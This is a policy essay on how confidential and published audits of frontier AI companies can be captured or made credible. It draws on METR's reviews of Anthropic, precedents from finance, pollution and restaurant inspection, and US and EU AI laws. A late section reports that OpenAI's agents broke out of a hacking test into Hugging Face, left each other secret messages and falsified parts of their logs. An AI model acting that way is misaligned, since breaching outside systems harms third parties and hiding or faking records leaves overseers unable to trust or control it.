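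METR's November estimate and the August statement measure different things, so the estimate doesn't prove the statement wrong. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with past progress. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that contribution would be about 1.2 times its old rate. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2).

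The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 at the top. These figures are rough, partly because AI was already helping with research during the earlier period. They suggest that Anthropic's public statement could well have been true but that the evidence didn't justify much confidence in it.

The distinction affected METR's view of Anthropic's safety policy. In its review of the same August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI's effect on research. Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, she said the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

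Outsiders can compare METR's published estimate with the threshold in Anthropic's policy and reach their own view. They could have done so as early as August if Anthropic had published its central estimate and range. Competitors would have learned from those numbers roughly how much AI was helping Anthropic, but not how to achieve the same result.

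## Whether secrecy makes it easier to capture the auditor

METR publicly criticised Anthropic's wording while relying on Anthropic for access to its models and records. An auditor that cared more about keeping its access might have let the wording pass. If the audit had been confidential, readers would have struggled to notice, because they could not have told a softened finding from one that was mild to begin with.

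An auditor can be captured without taking a bribe or even consciously deciding to favour the client. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that honest auditors unconsciously lean towards their clients, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. The same bias could affect audits of frontier AI, where much of the evidence is ambiguous.

### How a company gains influence

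A company that pays its auditor can stop paying. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment from the companies it assesses, but other evaluators think they should charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization accepts fair-market payment that never depends on the result, and that staff step aside if they have a financial interest. This policy stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but an auditor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please its client.

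A company that chooses its own auditor can avoid strict auditors, even when someone else pays. It can also end the auditor's access. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But nobody can study an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation, so evaluators who need such models depend on the company at least for access.

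Social ties and later jobs are harder to control. Evaluators and AI developers come from the same small field, and some are friends or former colleagues. EconoTimes reported that the METR team at Anthropic works in the company's offices. An evaluator who might later want a job at the company has a personal reason to avoid making enemies there, regardless of what their employer has agreed to.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence rules in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, leave large gaps. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

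Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented evaluator who co-founded an AI company, gave his shares to his sister, and left the company to assess it. Their father invests in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the assessment, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

Most of these gaps are easy to fix, since an evaluator can disclose a job offer or a donor's investments without revealing anything about the model. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because the evaluator knows the company can withdraw access even if it never threatens to.

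### A worked illustration

A simple model shows how secrecy and funding affect an auditor's choice. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault. Reporting it in full raises by *q* the chance that the company will end the relationship, which is worth *V* to the auditor. If the auditor softens the finding, there is a chance *r* that someone will find out, and the auditor would then lose *C* through penalties or damage to its reputation. An auditor that considers only these losses will soften the finding when *qV* is greater than *rC*.

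Let *q* be 20% and *C* be $1 million. If the company pays the auditor, the relationship is worth $1 million, so the expected loss from honesty is $200,000. If donors pay, the auditor risks only its access, which it values at $400,000, and the expected loss falls to $80,000. The table compares these losses with the expected cost of being found out.

| How others might find out | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of softening | Company pays | Donors pay |
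|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Private evidence, no further checks** | 5% | $50,000 | Softens | Softens |
| **Private evidence, random checks** | 15% | $150,000 | Softens | Reports in full |
| **Published evidence** | 30% | $300,000 | Reports in full | Reports in full |

Secrecy lowers *r*, which makes it safer for the auditor to soften its findings, while independent funding lowers *V*, so the auditor loses less by reporting honestly. In this example, donor funding isn't enough on its own to keep the auditor honest, but it is enough if a second auditor sometimes checks the private evidence.

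Publication can also make honesty riskier for the auditor. A company has more to lose from public criticism than from private criticism, so it may be more likely to retaliate. If publication doubled *q* to 40%, an auditor paid by the company would expect to lose $400,000 by being honest and would soften the finding after all. The auditor funded by donors would expect to lose $160,000 and would still report it in full. Publishing the evidence is therefore most effective at preventing capture when the company can't easily punish the auditor.

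Real auditors also care about doing their job properly, and some would report the fault whatever the consequences. The model is therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting what a particular auditor will do.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether changing these incentives makes auditors more honest. The state required many polluting factories to have an outside audit each year, but the factories chose and paid their own auditors.

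The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to study 473 factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the rest under the old one, so any later difference between the groups was probably due to the new system.

It made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
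2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Independent technicians revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

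Under the old system, auditors reported suspiciously many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary between factories), mostly because the worst polluters cut back. With more honest reports, the regulator could better tell which factories were breaking the law, so those factories had more reason to clean up.

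This reform changed auditors' incentives without relying on publicity, and the audit reports still went to the regulator. In the model's terms, the central fund and random assignment meant that an honest auditor no longer risked losing the client, while back-checks made a false report more likely to be caught. Many auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's main problem was its incentives rather than a shortage of competent auditors.

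The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI audits would also be harder to check than chimney smoke readings, which should be similar whichever technician takes them. Two experts can read the same transcripts and reasonably disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Back-checks would work best on the factual parts of an AI audit, such as how many attacks a monitoring system caught. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

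### Private criticism of accounting firms

The United States has long checked auditors partly in secret. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Brundage and colleagues used as the model for their "auditor of auditors". The PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years.

Each inspection report has two parts. The PCAOB publishes the first, which contains criticisms of individual audits without naming the clients. The second covers problems with the firm's quality controls, such as poor training or weak supervision, and is initially private. If the firm fixes these problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, the PCAOB's criticisms of them stay private permanently. Otherwise, the PCAOB publishes those criticisms.

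Under this rule, secrecy rewards a firm for fixing problems, and the threat of publication gives it a deadline. But the public may not learn of a problem for years. The PCAOB inspected Deloitte in 2007 and completed its report in May 2008, but published the private part only in October 2011. Until then, investors who relied on Deloitte's audits didn't know the PCAOB had been concerned that the firm's auditors put too much trust in what their clients' managers told them.

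Clients seem to pay more attention to the private criticisms, once published, than to those that are public from the start. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that the public parts of inspection reports had little effect on accounting firms' market shares. It concluded that the public knew less about the firms' quality than it had under the profession's earlier system of peer review, which disclosed weaknesses in quality control. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that firms lost market share after the PCAOB published its previously private criticisms of their quality controls.

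Nagy's result suggests that the threat of publication is a real incentive. It doesn't show that immediate publication would be better, because every firm whose problems were published had also failed to satisfy the regulator in time. Clients may have been reacting to that failure as much as to the problems themselves.

Inspections can also improve audits without full publication. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared foreign accounting firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms in countries that refused to allow inspections. It found that auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from Gujarat that auditors do better work when someone may check it.

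The overseer of auditors can be captured too. From 2015, the accounting firm KPMG hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and used them to get confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG staff then re-reviewed those audits to improve the inspection results. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission over this and other misconduct. The lists were valuable because they were secret, and the prospect of a job at KPMG helped the firm get them.

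### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators in September 2026. The precedent includes well-documented failures.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described the New York Fed as too deferential to the banks it supervised. Examiners were afraid to contradict their managers, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within their first three weeks on the job.

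The New York Fed hadn't intended to publish the report. The public saw it only because the official inquiry into the financial crisis later released it.

Beim had recommended hiring people who would speak up. In 2011, the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change this conclusion and dismissed her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this.

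Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in September 2014. In one recording, a senior supervisor described a Goldman Sachs deal as "legal but shady." The supervisors questioned the bank about the deal but worried about seeming too aggressive. Courts dismissed Segarra's lawsuit because the law she relied on didn't cover her case, so they never decided why she lost her job.

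Segarra was one examiner at one bank, and she chose what to record. But her recordings fit what Beim had heard from New York Fed staff several years earlier. In November 2014, shortly before a Senate hearing on the subject, the Federal Reserve announced a review of whether its leaders heard dissenting opinions from examiners. Beim's private report had given the New York Fed much the same warning in 2009, but there was no public pressure to act on it.

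The public can't easily tell when a bank examiner is too lenient, because US law keeps most examination findings secret. One reason for the secrecy is that disclosing a bank's weaknesses could cause a run. AI companies face less of this kind of risk, so the argument is weaker for AI audits.

Other evidence about bank supervision is more favourable. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), the New York Fed economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared similar banks that received different amounts of supervision because of their size rank within their districts. They found that the more closely supervised banks had less risky loans but grew just as fast. Examiners can therefore do useful work even if some of them are too deferential.

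Evidence on regulators' later jobs in industry is also mixed. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. If banks hired regulators mainly to reward leniency, more would probably leave when enforcement was lax. Banks may value people who understand strict rules, which would give regulators a reason to be competent and demanding. The study couldn't rule out favours in individual cases.

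### How relationships affected METR's reports

METR was unusually open in its *Frontier Risk Report* about how its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

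METR also let companies withdraw silently at any time before they approved non-public information for the report. A company that disliked its private results could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, but said it stood by its claims and conclusions.

Some of these choices are reasonable by themselves, since a careful auditor shouldn't publish a claim it can't defend. But an auditor that needs a company's goodwill may demand more proof for an unflattering claim than for a flattering one. Readers can't check for this, because they see only the claims that METR kept.

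METR's concern that companies might stop inviting outside investigators also affected its report on the Hugging Face attack. The illustration involves the same fear of losing access, but METR was also worried about access for other investigators. Concern for the public good can therefore push an auditor in the same direction as self-interest.

A company's response to a draft can also make it hard to tell whether the auditor has softened its views. An earlier version of METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the issues in its final report and some in other ways, such as in conversation.

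That is how an audit should work. But if METR had instead dropped half of its criticisms to please Anthropic, the numbers could have been the same. METR could help readers tell the difference by publishing a list of the issues it raised, with a line on how each was resolved. The list could describe confidential issues in general terms.

METR's funding gives it some protection against capture. METR says on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

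METR accepts large amounts of free computing credits, as it did for the Hugging Face investigation, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Credits can't pay salaries, so they are less of a temptation than cash. But if a company stopped providing free credits, an evaluator whose research depends on them would have to replace them or do less research. An independent fund could buy the credits at the normal price, which would remove this source of influence without changing what the evaluator can see.

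### Gyges's critique

The strongest attack on METR's independence came soon after Amodei's essay, when Gyges (2026) concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that, under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result.

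Gyges also points out that free credits are worth cash to the companies that sell them. There are also indirect links through donors. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation that METR split off from.

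METR has since received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would go to METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom work on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. Finally, METR has no legal authority over Anthropic, which can remove evaluators it dislikes. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of supervision.

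### How well METR can answer

METR once rejected the role that Gyges says it can't perform. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said it hadn't intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", and described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. This is a fair answer to the charge that METR pretended to be a regulator, but it is less relevant now that METR has staff inside Anthropic and publishes assessments that companies cite as independent checks.

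The best reply to the concern about capture is METR's record in 2026. It includes METR's May criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published although Anthropic could have vetoed it, and the frank November account of redactions. A fully captured auditor probably would not have published any of these.

This record shows that METR can criticise Anthropic, but not how often it holds back. METR's broad conclusions about current risk have mostly agreed with Anthropic's. That isn't evidence of capture, because the risk may really have been low. But an auditor's independence is hard to judge until the auditor disagrees with a company about something that would be very expensive to change.

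Gyges's objections also differ in strength. The donor links are indirect. For them to affect an audit, someone at Coefficient Giving would have to want METR to go easy on Anthropic and be able to influence METR through another organisation's grant. METR's range of donors makes this harder. Staff numbers matter less if the evaluators can choose which records to sample, as bank examiners do because they can't watch every transaction. The social ties are a more serious problem because they affect the people who make the judgements. METR could reduce this problem by assigning staff without close friends at the company and by publishing the review of conflicts that Gyges proposes.

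Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. In terms announced a month later, Anthropic gave up its veto over the embedded team's reports, but it did so voluntarily. A legal right of access would do much more to reduce the auditor's fear of exclusion. But New York Fed examiners had legal powers and public salaries and still deferred to banks, so giving METR's job to a government agency wouldn't by itself prevent capture.

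### Checking the private evidence

Gyges and the defenders of METR can't settle how often METR softens its findings, because outsiders can't see the evidence it left out. In Gujarat, technicians solved a similar problem by going back to repeat the measurements. METR's November assessment of Anthropic has had no public check of this kind, and British legislators recently tried to see the evidence but failed.

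On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was too sensitive to give to the committee. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

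Anthropic has some reason for caution, since a parliamentary committee has many members and staff and usually works in public. But a second evaluator could repeat METR's work under the same confidentiality terms, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits in general. For this to work like a back-check, someone other than Anthropic or METR would have to choose the evaluator, and METR would have to know in advance that any of its assessments might be repeated.

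## Public trust and legal duties to publish

Public trust in an audit is how far people rely on it, and that trust is warranted when it roughly matches the audit's quality. The redactions that Anthropic defended to the British committee won't necessarily reduce public trust in METR's work, because most people will hear only the conclusion.

When audits are published, public confidence can fail to match the quality of the audit. A long report with no bad news may reassure readers even if the auditor was careless, because they can't see what the auditor failed to check. If a careful auditor publishes twelve faults, the same readers may be alarmed, even if the company has fixed them all. A company that wants public confidence therefore has some reason to prefer the careless auditor.

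### What surveys and experiments have measured

In a 2025 survey of about 3,000 American adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 72% thought independent experts should test the safety of AI. Fewer than half chose the government or the companies. Brundage and colleagues cite similar polling, along with research from other industries in which audited claims seemed more credible than a company's word alone.

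Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries for *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Three in four said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as independent review or certification. These answers are about hypothetical audits, so they don't show how people would react to a real report that disclosed faults.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 about AI systems with and without a label showing that the system had passed an audit. The label increased people's trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. People responded to the label without seeing the audit behind it, so a worthless audit might have had the same effect.

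Something similar happened with privacy seals on websites. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that sites certified by the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little checking, and dubious sites had the most to gain from its seal.

More detail doesn't always increase trust either. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec gave students in an online course one of three levels of detail about how an algorithm had calculated their grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a moderate explanation. Adding the full details removed that benefit. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, links trust to transparency and explainability, but also to familiarity with AI and to how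 much people trust each other in general.

None of these studies compared a confidential audit of a frontier model with a published one. An experiment could do so by showing people a good or a poor audit, with or without its evidence. If publication raised average trust in both audits from 50 to 60 out of 100, people would be no better at telling which one deserved their trust. If it instead raised trust in the good audit to 60 and lowered trust in the poor one to 40, average trust would stay at 50, but people's trust would match the audits' quality much better.

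### The 2009 bank stress tests

Bank regulators usually keep their findings secret, but in 2009 the US government published them for individual banks. It tested the 19 largest by estimating how much each would lose in a recession worse than forecasters expected. The estimated losses totaled about $600 billion over two years. On 7 May, the regulators announced that ten of the banks needed to raise about $75 billion in total and gave the figure for each one.

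*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) studied how banks' share prices moved around the announcement of the stress test results, after allowing for market-wide movements. Investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Share prices did worse at banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls. The paper concluded that the results helped calm the panic by giving investors information they lacked.

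This is good evidence that investors used the published figures, but weaker evidence that publication ended the panic, because the Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that couldn't raise its own. A bank that failed the test would therefore survive, so the regulators could report the failure honestly.

European regulators also published results for individual banks in July 2010, with less success. Only 7 of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Because the test was lenient, the published results made the banks look healthier than they were.

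The American test also used the same scenario for every bank, which let investors compare them. AI companies' risk reports have no common scenario. METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons in its *Frontier Risk Report*, so a reader couldn't use it to rank the four companies.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the A, B or C grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. Compared with the rest of California, the county also had about 20% fewer hospital admissions for food-related illness. The study became a standard example of how a simple published rating can protect the public.

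*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) challenged the finding on illness. More complete records showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

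Customers may still have responded to the grades, since the challenge concerned the finding on illness. Grades can influence where people eat without making anyone healthier, particularly if inspectors become more generous when a low grade would drive customers away. In an earlier study, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Daniel Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. He found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and that a New York restaurant's score did little to predict how it would do at its next inspection.

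A single published grade for an AI company could fail in the same ways. It would also be harder to check. Serious AI accidents are much rarer than food poisoning, so researchers would have little data on whether highly graded companies were safer.

### Employers who posted no audit

Since July 2023, a New York City law has required employers that use software to screen job applicants to commission a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary online. The law applies only if the software replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

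For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and legally required notices to applicants from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because nobody outside the companies knows how many used software the law covers. If 20 of the 391 employers used it, 18 audits would mean 90% complied. If 200 used it, the figure would be 9%. The researchers called this problem "null compliance".

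Nearly all the posted audits also gave favourable results, with almost every impact ratio above 0.8. Auditors calculate this ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Readers who see only the posted audits can't tell whether the software was fair or whether employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

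In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. A duty to publish therefore needs a public list of the companies it covers, so that people can tell when an audit is missing.

### Published audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by naming the platforms it covers. It requires each platform to give vetted researchers access to data and to pay for a yearly independent audit of its compliance. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its assessment of the risks it poses and its response to the auditor's recommendations.

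Platforms can remove confidential information from the public version of the report, as well as details that would weaken their security or harm users. But they have to send the complete report to the European Commission and a national regulator, with their reasons for each removal. These regulators can then check whether the platform removed something to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

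The first reports appeared in late 2024, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms. The reports give a separate conclusion on each of the law's duties, which shows outsiders far more than a one-line opinion would. Critics noted that the auditors often measured platforms against definitions and benchmarks the platforms supplied. Some auditors also declined to judge compliance with duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were among those the public most wanted to know about.

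The overall audit opinion is also easy to misread, because one negative conclusion makes it negative. Suppose an auditor checks 40 duties and a platform has a 98% chance of passing each, independently of the others. The chance of a negative opinion is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. A much worse platform, with a 90% chance of passing each duty, would get a negative opinion about 99% of the time. Readers need the conclusions on individual duties to tell the two platforms apart.

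### What AI laws require companies to publish

California's SB 53 is based partly on the legislature's finding that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit from access to information" about frontier systems (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York copied this wording in its RAISE Act. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that also requires audits.

The strictest duties in all three states apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Act let the Commission start enforcing those duties in August 2026. The table shows what each regime requires of the largest developers.

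| Regime | Status | Published | Sent to officials only | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, and summaries of the risk assessments for each new model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
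| **Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act** | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each yearly audit | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary | Summaries of the framework and model reports, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework, full model reports and incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

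The state laws mostly make existing practices compulsory. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before any of these laws took effect. New York requires slightly more than California, since the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. New York's financial regulator can also write further rules, a power that California's law doesn't broadly grant, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

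In all three states, a company can redact the documents it publishes, without prior approval, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Public-records laws don't apply to the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks, so journalists can't use those laws to get them.

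SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A company only has to say how much outside evaluators were involved in its risk assessments, and it could lawfully say they weren't involved at all. An earlier version would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists their removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents. New York also dropped its audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

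In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits. He argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. This objection to unwarranted trust applies at least as well to a law under which companies publish summaries that no outsider has to check.

### The first compulsory audits

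Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require them to read this material on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, assess the company's internal controls, and explain any significant failure to comply. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions.

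The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework and meets the law's other publication duties, not whether its models are safe. The company chooses and pays its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system. The law bars the company and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but a lenient auditor could still expect to be hired again.

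Illinois officials will see less than the European Commission does. The company sends them the redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version. The law exempts any full copies that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some. Adding a right to see the full report would let officials check the redactions without publishing any secrets.

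### Why SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's law had been in force for six months, but it didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
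3. A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no reported damage came close to $1 billion, which rules out the first three. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

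Whether the fourth category applies is debatable. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff, yet the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their logs. A regulator could argue that this behaviour fell outside the exclusion. It would still have to show that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law doesn't explain how to measure that risk.

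New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped. Even a reportable incident would have gone only to the state, and the public would have had to wait for an anonymized yearly summary. The EU's code seems more likely to cover such an attack because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents companies report, but those reports also go only to officials.

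In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) want California to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One simple change would be to require companies to report any case in which a model enters someone else's systems without permission, whatever the damage. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal people's data.

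### Checking a company against its own promises

SB 53 has been more useful for holding companies to what they publish. It requires a large developer to follow its own framework and forbids materially misleading statements about whether it does. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high hacking ability without the safeguards its framework required (Fortune, 2026). In September, the group said OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

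These are allegations by campaigners, not findings by a regulator, but the group could make them without access to OpenAI by comparing a public promise with a public record. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

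Congress may override the state laws before their effects are known. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bipartisan House draft from June that would override them for three years. According to DLA Piper, the draft, called the Great American AI Act, would also have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals.

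### Documents that only a subpoena reaches

US regulators can already demand records that no audit has published. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

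No federal law requires AI audits, but the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that its monitoring catches nearly all dangerous behaviour, investigators can ask for the internal results and compare them with that claim. The company can challenge a demand in court, but it has no right to redact the results or hold investigators to an agreed list of questions. California's attorney general is also investigating the OpenAI attack.

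Subpoenas weaken the argument that confidential audits encourage candour. An engineer may speak freely to an auditor who has promised not to publish, but that promise doesn't stop a regulator from demanding the auditor's notes. Companies that fear this may write less down, which would leave auditors and investigators with fewer records to examine.

A subpoena also gives access only to the agency, not the public. The FTC generally has to keep the documents confidential unless it brings a case, and it chooses whom to investigate, so its investigations can't replace regular audits. A case can expose a poor auditor as well as a dishonest company. In 2014, the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it publicly claimed to perform on the websites it certified. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

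## What arms inspections show about checking secrets

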